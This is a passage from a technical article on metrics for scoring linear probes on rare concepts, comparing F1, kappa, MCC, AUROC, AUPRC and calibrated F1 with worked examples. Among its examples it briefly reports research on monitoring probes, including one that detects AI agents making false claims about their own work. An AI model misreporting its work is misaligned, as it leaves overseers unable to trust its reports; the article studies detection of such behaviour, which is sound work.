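F1 is misleading in the first two rows, where the classifier finds nearly all the positives but almost none of the negatives. Neither classifier has a higher F1 than always answering "present", which would score 0.95 in the first row and 0.67 in the second. In the last two rows, where the positives are the rare class, F1 is low, as it should be.

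In reply, Gösgens and colleagues observe that all of these cases are explained by the constant baseline, which MCC has and F1 lacks. But kappa also has a constant baseline, and it gives low scores to the classifiers in the first two rows. Chicco and Jurman left kappa out of the comparison because it is sensitive to π and q, so their examples support MCC over F1 on common concepts but don't show that MCC is better than kappa.

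Their test on real data has the same limitation. They trained five kinds of classifier to tell 40 colon cancer patients from 22 healthy people by gene expression, so the positives were the majority, not a rare class. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC, 0.55, but a nearest-neighbour method had the highest F1 and accuracy, even though it recognised only 52% of the healthy people, compared with 69% for gradient boosting. Another classifier had an MCC of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.75, which is lower than the F1 of about 0.78 from always answering "cancer". Each test set had only about 12 people, although the figures are averages over ten runs.

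Another objection to MCC is that it is undefined for a probe that gives the same answer every time. According to Gösgens and colleagues, this was a large part of an earlier case against MCC by Sebastiani, who proposed a rescaled balanced accuracy instead. Gösgens and colleagues consider the problem easy to solve, because a constant answer carries no information and so should score 0, the same as guessing.

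### Properties that no measure can combine

Gösgens and colleagues tried to replace arguments from examples with formal properties, and proved which measures satisfy each one. The table gives their results for a single yes/no concept.

| Property | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | κ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Symmetry between "present" and "absent" | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
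| Symmetry between labels and answers | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Distance | yes | no | no | no | no |

A measure is monotone if correcting an error on a fixed test set always raises the score. It is strongly monotone if, in addition, adding a correct answer to the test set always raises the score and adding an error always lowers it. F1 is not strongly monotone because adding a true negative leaves it unchanged. Kappa is not strongly monotone either, because adding an error can raise it, but only when kappa is already negative, as in Delgado and Tibau's examples.

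A measure has the distance property if a linear rescaling turns it into a distance. Accuracy has this property because the error rate is a distance. If a probe disagrees with the labels on 1.4% of tokens and the labels are wrong on 0.5%, the probe is wrong on at most 1.9%. The property would also be useful in a measure for rare concepts, since their labels often contain mistakes.

No measure for yes/no classification can be monotone, have a constant baseline and be a distance. The proof uses a test set with one positive. If the baseline is constant, marking one random token has the same expected score as marking two. If the measure is a distance, the triangle inequality limits the score for marking the positive and one other token. Together these conditions imply that a probe with one miss and one false alarm scores no higher than a probe with one miss and two false alarms, which contradicts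 monotonicity.

Gösgens and colleagues would rather give up the distance property, so they recommend MCC for yes/no problems because it has all the others. They also note that the angle whose cosine is the MCC is a true distance, with an approximately constant baseline. Even fairly good labels can leave a lot of uncertainty about a probe. Probe B's MCC of 0.560 corresponds to an angle of 56°. If its labels had an MCC of 0.9 with the truth, or 26°, the angle between Probe B and the truth could be anywhere from 30° to 82°, and its true MCC anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.87.

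Some of these properties matter less for probes. A measure doesn't need to treat labels and answers alike, because they play different roles. Someone probing for a rare concept is also unlikely to swap "present" and "absent" on purpose. F1's lack of a constant baseline matters little at a prevalence of 1%. The table gives good reasons to avoid F1 for common concepts, but rather weak ones for rare concepts.

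### How often the measures disagree

Gösgens and colleagues also counted disagreements between measures in a live forecasting service, Yandex.Weather. Its model estimates the probability of rain or snow at 12 times, from ten minutes to two hours ahead. They turned the probabilities into yes/no forecasts with six different thresholds and logged the results for 12 days. For each day, forecast time and pair of thresholds, they checked whether two measures ranked the two thresholds in the same order. The table shows how often the measures disagreed.

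| Measures | All forecasts | Ten minutes ahead | Two hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ and F1 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| F1 and MCC | 3.4% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| κ and MCC | 6.7% | 0.6% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy and κ | 37.5% | 14.4% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy and F1 | 41.0% | 14.4% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 96.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% |

Kappa and F1 nearly always agreed, and kappa disagreed with MCC about twice as often as with F1. Both results fit the algebra for an uncommon event. In the ten-minute data, rain or snow fell in about 5% of cases, so F1 and kappa could differ by at most about 0.11. The actual differences were much smaller because the gap is c(1 − κ) and these forecasts were very good, so κ was high.

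Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed almost every time. A high threshold raises accuracy by avoiding false alarms, while a low one raises balanced accuracy by avoiding misses. All six sets of forecasts came from the same model, so these percentages show how often the measures rank thresholds differently. The measures might disagree more or less often about probes with different directions.

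## How the threshold changes the score of a good direction

Two probes with the same direction can differ only in their threshold, as the rain forecasts did. They may then score very differently on accuracy, kappa and F1.

### One direction, four thresholds

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, with a mean of 0 for negatives, a mean of 3 for positives, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Normal scores are a fair approximation for many probes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that the scores of their language-model probes were largely normal within each class.

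With a prevalence of 1%, a test set of 10,000 tokens has 100 positives. The table gives the counts to expect at four thresholds.

| Threshold | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 (midpoint between the means) | 93 | 661 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 93.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2.77 (best for F1) | 59 | 27 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 99.3% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3.03 (best for accuracy) | 49 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 99.4% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
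| 4.00 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 99.2% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Every row uses the same direction, so AUROC is always about 0.98, but F1 and kappa vary by a factor of about three across the rows. In each row, F1 and kappa are within 0.015 of each other, as they must be at this prevalence, so reporting both would not reveal the problem.

The midpoint is a common-sense threshold for a difference-of-means probe, while logistic regression trained on the natural mix of tokens would learn the threshold of 3.03. A researcher who compared the two methods by F1 could get 0.22 for difference of means and 0.61 for logistic regression, and conclude that logistic regression had found a much better direction when both had found the same one.

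The threshold can reverse the ranking of two directions. A direction whose class means were only two standard deviations apart would have an AUROC of 0.92 and a best possible F1 of about 0.32. This direction is clearly worse, but its F1 at its best threshold is higher than the better direction's F1 at the midpoint.

### Class weights move the threshold

When a researcher gives each positive example a weight of c, logistic regression behaves as if positives were c times as common. In the ideal case, only the intercept changes, and it rises by ln c.

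In the example, the log-odds rise by 3 for each unit of score, so weighting the positives by c lowers the threshold by (ln c)/3. A weight of 99 balances the classes and lowers the threshold from 3.03 to 1.50, the midpoint. Precision then falls from 0.80 to 0.12, and recall rises from 0.49 to 0.93. Discarding negatives until the classes are equal in size has the same effect. A weight of 10 would give an F1 of 0.52, and the best weight for F1 is about 2.2. The causality probe from *Pride and Prejudice* was trained with a weight of about 150, which may explain some of its false alarms.

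When the share of positives changes, the direction probably changes less than the threshold. The formula for Fisher's discriminant, a difference of means corrected for covariance, does not contain the share of positives, and Ying and colleagues found that directions from logistic regression behaved very much like Fisher's.

Class weights change the direction when a straight boundary fits the data badly, because they then determine which part of the boundary matters most. The threshold still needs tuning after weighting. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset on which the best possible F1 was 67.5%. Without threshold tuning, the best classifier was a support vector machine with class weights, which reached 58.0%. Tuning its threshold afterwards raised its F1 to the optimum. Logistic regression never got above 56.5%,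 because the true boundary curved too much for it.

A researcher who wants class weights for another reason can subtract ln c from the intercept after training, or simply choose a new threshold.

### The best threshold for F1 is half the best F1

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often inputs are positive, so that, for example, 30% of the inputs given a probability of 0.3 are positive. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a calibrated classifier maximizes F1 by answering "present" whenever the probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve.

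The rule follows from writing F1 as 2TP divided by the number of positives plus the number of "present" answers. If a token has probability p of being positive, marking it "present" adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the ratio rises only if 2p exceeds the current F1. In the example, the best F1 is 0.633, and a token at the threshold of 2.77 has a 0.316 probability of being positive, about half of that. The same argument for kappa gives a probability threshold of π + κ(1 − 2π)/2, which is 0.318 here, so the best thresholds for F1 and kappa are practically the same when the concept is rare.

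The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above one half, the threshold that maximizes accuracy. It also gets lower as the probe gets worse. A probe with no information assigns every token the concept's base rate, π. This is more than half the F1 of always answering "present", so the probe maximizes F1 by labeling every token "present".

Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles and set the thresholds to maximize the average F1 over all terms. Their preprocessing had probably removed the words that identify some rare terms, and the classifier assigned several of these terms to more than a third of the test articles. It predicted "Platypus" 980 times, nearly as often as "Adult", using a threshold of 0.00023. The best F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005. Such a low score would have been obvious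 if "Platypus" had been the only term, but it hardly affected the average. When hundreds of probes are tuned this way, checking how often each one predicts "present" can reveal the problem.

F1 also has a second oddity: the best label for one token depends on the probabilities of the others. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an input with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, marking the input as positive raises the expected F1. If all the other inputs have a probability of 0.5, the best threshold is about one third, and the same input should stay unmarked. If each kind of error carried a fixed penalty instead, the decision would depend only on the input's own probability.

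The rule of setting the threshold at half the best F1 fails if the probabilities aren't calibrated, and class weights break calibration. With balanced weights, the probe in the example would give a probability of 0.979 to tokens at the best threshold, although only 31.6% of them are positive. But a probe doesn't need calibrated probabilities to reach the best F1. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks inputs in the order of their true probabilities reaches the best F1 at some threshold. The researcher can find that threshold by trying every possible one on labelled data.

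### Why the threshold needs its own data

Trying every threshold on the test set and reporting the best result inflates the score, particularly when positives are few. The causality probe, for example, had an F1 of 0.60. If three of its six false alarms happened to have the lowest scores among its twelve "present" answers, a slightly higher threshold would remove them and raise F1 to 0.71. If one of the missed tokens was just below the threshold, a slightly lower one would raise F1 to 0.67. Choosing the best threshold on the test set exploits whichever chance arrangement of scores raises F1 most, and that arrangement will not recur in new text.

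Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and argue that F1 is especially prone to it. Accuracy at any threshold depends on all the examples, but F1 at a high threshold depends on the few that pass it, so its estimate is much noisier. They show this with a classifier that assigns random scores, for which the best strategy is to mark every example as positive. If the top-scoring example happens to be positive, marking it alone looks better than marking everything in samples of up to about (1 − π)/π² examples, which is 9,900 at a prevalence of 1%. In simulations with a million examples each, the chosen threshold marked almost everything when positives were common and almost nothing when they were very rare.

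The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on a separate validation set and then keep it fixed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text. It selects the threshold with the best macro-F1 on validation data and uses it for every later test.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took their validation and test data from different sources so that the threshold couldn't benefit from similarities between the two. They chose thresholds that minimized a weighted error, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates, a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm if fewer than one prompt in 11 is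 an attack.

Even a carefully chosen threshold may not work on different data. One of their linear probes averages its scores over all the tokens of a prompt. With a threshold chosen on short prompts, it missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones, where a few incriminating tokens hardly change the average. A variant that used the highest value of a moving average missed only 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average. We can't infer much about the direction from either result, since the two probes were trained in the same way.

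Guaranteeing a low false-positive rate requires enough negatives in the validation set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that at least 59 independent negatives are needed to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. If the threshold is set at the highest score among 59 negatives, the guarantee fails only if all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 negatives. The guarantee also assumes that later inputs resemble the validation data. In one of Gao's tests, a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7%.

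### AUROC

AUROC does not require a threshold because it uses only the order of the scores. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It also equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5.

For normal scores with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d = 3, AUROC is 0.983. We can also use the formula to roughly compare the earlier probes, whose thresholds differ. Probe B's counts imply a d of about 3.1 and an AUROC of 0.986, while Probe C's imply a d of about 2.6 and an AUROC of 0.965. If their scores are normal, Probe B has the better direction as well as the better threshold for F1.

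Kantamneni and colleagues used AUROC for all 113 of their probing datasets because they wanted a measure that did not depend on thresholds. They also used it on validation data to choose each probe's settings. This suited their question of whether features from sparse autoencoders make better probe inputs than raw activations. F1 could have obscured the comparison because it also depends on how well each method's threshold is placed.

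Reporting AUROC next to F1 can show whether a probe's errors come from its threshold. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports both for probes that separate true answers from false ones, on test sets with nearly equal classes, and computes F1 at a fixed probability threshold of 0.5. On a set of simple factual statements, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.00 but an F1 of 0.938. Its ranking was almost perfect, so a different threshold would have avoided nearly all of its errors.

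The same study shows that F1 can be high or low for a detector whose scores carry no information. One method sampled several answers to a question and measured how often they matched exactly. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.50 for both Llama and Mistral, but its F1 was 0.675 for Llama and 0.038 for Mistral. Llama's F1 is about what always answering "present" would score on balanced classes, and Mistral's is what a threshold that almost nothing passes would produce.

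AUROC is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, so it does not depend on prevalence. This makes AUROC easier to compare across concepts, but it can be high even when a probe raises many false alarms. In the normal example, the AUROC is 0.98, and a random negative outscores a random positive only 1.7% of the time. But there are 9,900 negatives, so on average 168 of them outscore each positive. At the midpoint threshold, seven out of eight "present" answers are wrong.

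The average of 168 also overstates how many negatives outscore a typical positive. Only about 13 outscore the median positive, and a few low-scoring positives account for most of the total. AUROC depends heavily on how the probe ranks these hardest positives, which a detector with a high threshold would miss anyway. Hand and colleagues warn that a measure averaged over many thresholds can rank classifiers wrongly for the threshold someone will use.

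### AUPRC, and the dispute over imbalance

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. The area under it, AUPRC, is usually estimated by average precision, which is the mean of the precisions calculated with the threshold set at each positive's score. Random scores have an expected precision of π at every threshold, so the chance level of AUPRC is π. The normal example has an AUPRC of about 0.68 at a prevalence of 1%, but the same score distributions would give 0.98 with classes of equal size.

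*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends precision and recall for imbalanced data. Its simulation compared 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. At one point on a classifier's ROC curve, there were 500 hits in both cases, but 160 false alarms in the first and 1,600 in the second. Precision at that point fell from about 75% to 25%, while the ROC curve did not change.

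They also tested programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. Both programs did better than chance, which would give an AUPRC of about 0.008, but a biologist who saw only RNAmicro's AUROC would probably expect far more of its top candidates to be real than actually are.

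McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the widespread belief that AUPRC is generally the better measure for rare classes. They found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without citing anyone. Their argument starts from two formulas, in which the average runs over thresholds set at the scores of the positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

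AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false-positive rate/q)

AUPRC gives much more weight to false positives at high thresholds, because the predicted-positive rate q is small there, while AUROC weights all false positives equally. On the 10,000-token test set, moving the highest-ranked positive from second place to first, past one negative, raises average precision by 0.005. Moving the 95th positive from 800th place to 799th raises it by 0.0000015. Each move raises AUROC by about 0.000001.

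McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher-ranked mistake always raises AUPRC more. For average precision, this is only a strong tendency. If the only two positives are in 10th and 12th place, moving the lower one up a place helps slightly more than moving the higher one up a place. Their main point, that the two measures emphasize different mistakes, still holds.

They recommend AUROC when the classifier's eventual use is unknown or when misses do serious harm, and AUPRC when people will act only on the top-scoring cases and false positives are expensive. They warn that AUPRC favours groups in which positives are common. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved overall AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the second. A researcher who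 uses AUPRC to choose a layer for a probe could likewise pick one that works mainly on the kind of text where the concept is most frequent.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly discuss what readers will conclude from a figure, while McDermott and colleagues mostly discuss which model a measure selects. One of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations supports McDermott and colleagues' argument. It compared two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, one of which ranked more positives at the very top. That classifier had the higher AUPRC both when the classes were equal in size and when there were ten times as many negatives as positives, so the difference comes from AUPRC's emphasis on top ranks and does not require imbalance.

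For a probe, the choice between AUPRC and AUROC depends on what the researcher will do with the scores. AUPRC suits a researcher who reads the top-scoring tokens to find out what a direction represents, because it emphasizes the top of the ranking. AUROC is the better fit for testing whether the activations separate the two classes at all, since that question gives no reason to care more about the top. Anyone who reports AUPRC should also give the prevalence π, because an AUPRC of 0.10 is no better than chance for a concept with a prevalence of 10% but far above chance for one with a prevalence of 0.1%.

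### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A probe that monitors a deployed model works at one threshold, which usually depends on how many false alarms people can tolerate. The natural measure is then recall at the false-positive rate they can accept. In the normal example, recall is 91% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 75% at 1%, and 46% at 0.1%. Like AUROC, this measure does not depend on prevalence, so a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee good precision. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, a false-positive rate of 1% would give 75 hits and 99 false alarms.

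*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1% because users might accept having 1% of samples flagged. Recall at that rate was low on all but one of its datasets. The paper says a probe that filters samples for a stronger monitor could reasonably operate at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, where it finds many more of the positives.

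A probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a low false-positive rate. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a linear probe to detect false claims in AI agents' reports on their own work. Its AUROC was 0.979, which would imply a recall of about 71% at a false-positive rate of 1% if the scores for honest and deceptive runs were normally distributed with equal spread. The actual recall was 18.9%, or 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It rose to 56.8% at a false-positive rate of 2% and 100% at 5%. A few honest runs with very high scores could produce this pattern, because they would barely affect AUROC but would force the threshold up.

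A change to a probe's training can improve its results at a chosen threshold while lowering its AUROC. Gao trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request, then retrained it with an objective that covered only false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The approach is not reliable, because a version designed for 5% did worse than the original, with recall falling from 71.9% to 57.4%.

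This measure is noisy because a false-positive rate of 1% on a few hundred negatives depends on only two or three of them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. Like AUROC, this averages over many thresholds, but only those a detector might use.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per token, per turn or per run. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of single turns that raise a false alarm, but they measure recall over whole runs, which average 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs. Gao similarly calculates that a rate of 5% per attempt becomes 40% per task for an agent that makes ten attempts. When a probe scores every token of a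 long text, even a very low false-positive rate per token can mean a false alarm on almost every document.

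## How the make-up of the test set changes the score

A probe with the same direction and threshold can get a very different F1 or kappa on another test set. Recall depends only on the positives and the false-positive rate only on the negatives, so on average neither changes when a researcher randomly adds or removes examples of one class. Precision depends on both classes, so it changes with their proportions.

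### Precision at different prevalences

As shares of the test set, the true positives are π × recall and the false positives are (1 − π) × false-positive rate, so

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate].

Probe B's recall is 66 times its false-positive rate. It therefore correctly labels two examples "present" for every three it wrongly labels "present" when the test set has 99 negatives per positive, but 66 for every one when the test set has equal numbers of each.

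The table keeps Probe B's recall at 0.80 and its false-positive rate at 0.012.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | κ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.894 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.894 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.894 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.894 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.894 |

F1 keeps rising with prevalence, while kappa peaks at about 0.84 near a prevalence of 20% and then falls. At 90% prevalence, Probe B's misses make up 18% of the test set and the negatives only 10%, so about two thirds of its "absent" predictions are wrong. Balanced accuracy stays the same because it depends only on recall and the false-positive rate, and AUROC would not change either.

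F1 and kappa scores are therefore not directly comparable between concepts with different prevalences. Suppose a probe has a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on a concept with 20% prevalence. It is worse than Probe B on both rates, but its F1 is 0.74 and its kappa is 0.68, while Probe B scores about 0.53 on both metrics.

The same concept can have very different frequencies in two datasets. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, compared two collections of labelled images that researchers use to explain image classifiers. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in one collection and 0.5% of those in the other. A dog probe with Probe B's two rates would have an F1 of 0.85 on the first collection and 0.38 on the second.

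Choosing a new threshold for each test set reduces the difference in F1 between them but doesn't remove it. In the previous section's example with normally distributed scores, the best possible F1 was 0.63 at a prevalence of 1%. With the same probe direction and classes of equal size, it would be 0.93.

This dependence is a problem for some uses of the score but not others. When a concept is rarer, more of the tokens that a probe marks are false alarms, and a lower F1 correctly reflects that for someone who reads those tokens. But the dependence is a nuisance for someone who wants to know whether the probe itself has changed. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a fraud detector whose AUPRC fell over time. The share of fraudulent transactions fell too, so the AUPRC alone couldn't show whether the detector had become worse at recognising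 fraud.

### Balanced test sets

The common remedy is to test on equal numbers of positives and negatives. A probe that always predicts "absent" then scores only 50%, and accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained linear probes to detect errors in references that a language model had written from memory, with a separate probe for each field, such as the authors or the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). They discarded examples of the larger class from both the training and test data until the two classes were equal in size, so that a probe couldn't get high accuracy by always predicting the larger class.

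Before balancing, about 14% of the model's author lists were correct, compared with about 54% of its DOIs. If the probes for both fields caught 85% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15% of the correct entries, both would have an accuracy of 85% on balanced test sets. On the references as the model wrote them, 87% of the unflagged DOIs would be correct, but only 48% of the unflagged author lists. Chen and colleagues mostly report AUROC, which would have been about the same without the balancing.

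Palit and colleagues used 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They set the threshold at the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes and measured accuracy. This is a reasonable way to compare layers of a network, which was their purpose, but the results are weak evidence of how well the probes would do on ordinary text, where a concept such as toxicity may be rare.

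Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on a balanced test set. The table shows three ways it could reach that accuracy, and the scores each would give at a prevalence of 1%.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy, balanced set | Precision at 1% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.09 | 0.17 |

From the balanced accuracy figure alone, a reader cannot tell an excellent detector of a rare concept from one whose "present" answers are mostly wrong. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately would solve this, provided the test set has enough negatives to measure a low rate. Palit and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for validation, which gave them 1,000 negatives per concept. If a probe raised no false alarms on those negatives, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At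 a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 0.80, a rate that high would mean a precision of only 0.21.

Balancing the classes can discard nearly all the negatives. *SPARC* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders, used 112,699 images with 601 yes/no labels. For each label, it matched the positives with an equal number of randomly chosen negatives and set aside 15% of these examples for testing. A label with 100 positives would have 15 positives and 15 negatives in its test set, so the false-positive rate could only change in steps of about 6.7 percentage points.

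Balancing is also unnecessary for metrics that don't depend on prevalence, such as AUROC and recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested on equal classes so that imbalance wouldn't skew these two metrics, but extra negatives would have let them set the 1% threshold more accurately. Extra negatives also helped in training when positives were scarce. With only one to ten positives, using all 1,750 negatives in their spam dataset instead of a balanced sample raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for the five best probes, though it made no difference on average with 50 to 150 positives.

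Balancing the test set makes more sense when people have to label each example by hand and can manage only a few hundred. But negatives of a rare concept are usually easy to find, because almost any text contains them.

### Calibrated F1

Instead of discarding examples, a researcher can calculate what F1 would be at another prevalence. Siblini and colleagues choose a reference prevalence, π₀, and multiply the false positives by a weight:

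w = π(1 − π₀)/[π₀(1 − π)]

calibrated precision = TP/(TP + w × FP)

calibrated F1 = 2TP/(2TP + w × FP + FN).

The weight is the factor by which the number of negatives per positive would change if the prevalence went from π to π₀. For Probe B and a reference prevalence of 50%, w is 1/99, so its 120 false alarms count as 1.2. Its calibrated F1 is 160/(160 + 1.2 + 20) = 0.88, the same as in the first table. Written in rates, the formula is

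calibrated F1 = 2 × recall/[1 + recall + ((1 − π₀)/π₀) × false-positive rate],

which no longer contains π.

Siblini and colleagues tested this on a million artificial examples, whose scores followed two overlapping normal distributions. As they lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, ordinary F1 and AUPRC changed a lot, while the calibrated versions stayed nearly constant. They also compared the formula with an older method, which discards random examples until the test set has the desired prevalence, repeats this many times and averages the scores. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, the two methods gave almost the same AUPRC, but the older one needed 1,000 random samples.

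Ramaswamy and colleagues normalised average precision for the same reason. They trained linear probes on a network's image features to test whether the concepts that researchers use to explain a classifier's decisions, such as "bed", are easier to learn than the classes it predicts, such as "bedroom". Average precision needs no threshold, and normalising it let them compare concepts and classes with very different frequencies. They set the reference prevalence to 1/365 for a classifier with 365 kinds of scene. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes, so the concepts were generally harder to learn. Without normalisation, some of that gap could have come from differences in frequency.

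A drawback of calibration is that the choice of π₀ determines how heavily false alarms count, which can change which probe scores higher. Probe C has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. At a reference prevalence of 1%, its calibrated F1 is 0.15 and Probe B's is 0.53. At 50%, Probe C scores 0.90 and Probe B 0.88. Probe C scores higher than Probe B once the reference prevalence exceeds about 41%.

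Siblini and colleagues found the same effect when they ranked 30 models on each of several hundred public datasets. On four very imbalanced datasets, metrics calibrated to a prevalence of 50% gave rankings closer to AUROC's than to those of the original metrics. They recommend a reference prevalence close to the real one unless there is a specific reason not to use it. For a probe, a sensible choice is the concept's frequency in the text the probe will run on. Comparing many concepts requires a single shared value, which should be roughly as low as the concepts' frequencies.

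Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used calibrated F1 to label the features of sparse autoencoders. Their data were posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They counted a feature as present in a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold. For each feature and tag, they tried 19 thresholds, from 5% to 95%, and kept the highest calibrated F1. Ordinary F1 would have favoured common tags over rare ones.

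They settled on a reference prevalence of 0.1% after several rounds of trial and error, judging the results by whether amplifying a feature made the model write about the matching topic. At that prevalence, a percentage point of false positives counts 999 times as much as a percentage point of missed positives. A reference prevalence of 50% worked badly. They hypothesise that a low value favours features that are active throughout a post on the topic and penalises those that respond to a passing mention. If so, the best reference prevalence for matching features to labels may depend little on how common the labels are.

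Calibration doesn't make a small sample more informative. Suppose a researcher tests Probe B on 100 positives and 100 negatives and calibrates the result to a prevalence of 1%, so that each false alarm counts as 99. If the probe finds 80 of the positives, its calibrated F1 will be 0.89 with no false alarms, 0.57 with one and 0.42 with two. Probe B would produce no false alarms in about 30% of such samples. Calibrating from a natural sample to a balanced one is much safer because it shrinks errors in the false-positive count.

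### Changing the ratio in an experiment

In part of their comparison of sparse-autoencoder features with raw activations, Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples across 19 evenly spaced values from 5% to 95%, with the same share in the training and test sets. For each dataset and share, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with five standard methods, such as logistic regression, and once with the sparse-autoencoder probes added.

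The additional probes gave no meaningful improvement at any ratio, although they were sometimes the chosen method. This is fairly good evidence that sparse autoencoders have no special advantage on imbalanced data, at least down to 5% positives, but many concepts are much rarer than that.

The training and test ratios changed together, so the design depended on AUROC, which the test ratio doesn't affect on average. Any trend in AUROC had to come from training. F1 and kappa would have changed even if every probe had stayed the same. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, F1 would rise from 0.29 at 5% positives to 0.88 at 95%. Kappa would be 0.22 at both ends and 0.60 at 50%. The experiment therefore can't show how F1 or kappa respond to better or worse training.

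### Which negatives

Two test sets with the same prevalence can give different scores if their negatives differ. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If all the negatives are people who aren't politicians, the probe may detect political content in general, including phrases such as "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, very few will be names of other people, so the probe may detect people in general.

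The paper-title neuron described earlier had an F1 above 0.95 against random negatives, although more than half of its activations were on section headings. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a million tokens of scientific papers include 1,000 tokens in titles and 1,200 in section headings, and a neuron is active on exactly these tokens. A balanced probing set with all 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens would contain about one heading token, and the neuron's F1 on that set would be 0.9995. On the full text, its precision would be 0.45 and its F1 0.63.

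Calibration would give roughly the right answer on average here, but the answer for any one sample would depend on how many heading tokens it happened to contain. About 30% of such samples would contain none, and their calibrated F1 would be 1. To find this kind of error, a researcher has to run the probe on a large amount of ordinary text and read what it marks.

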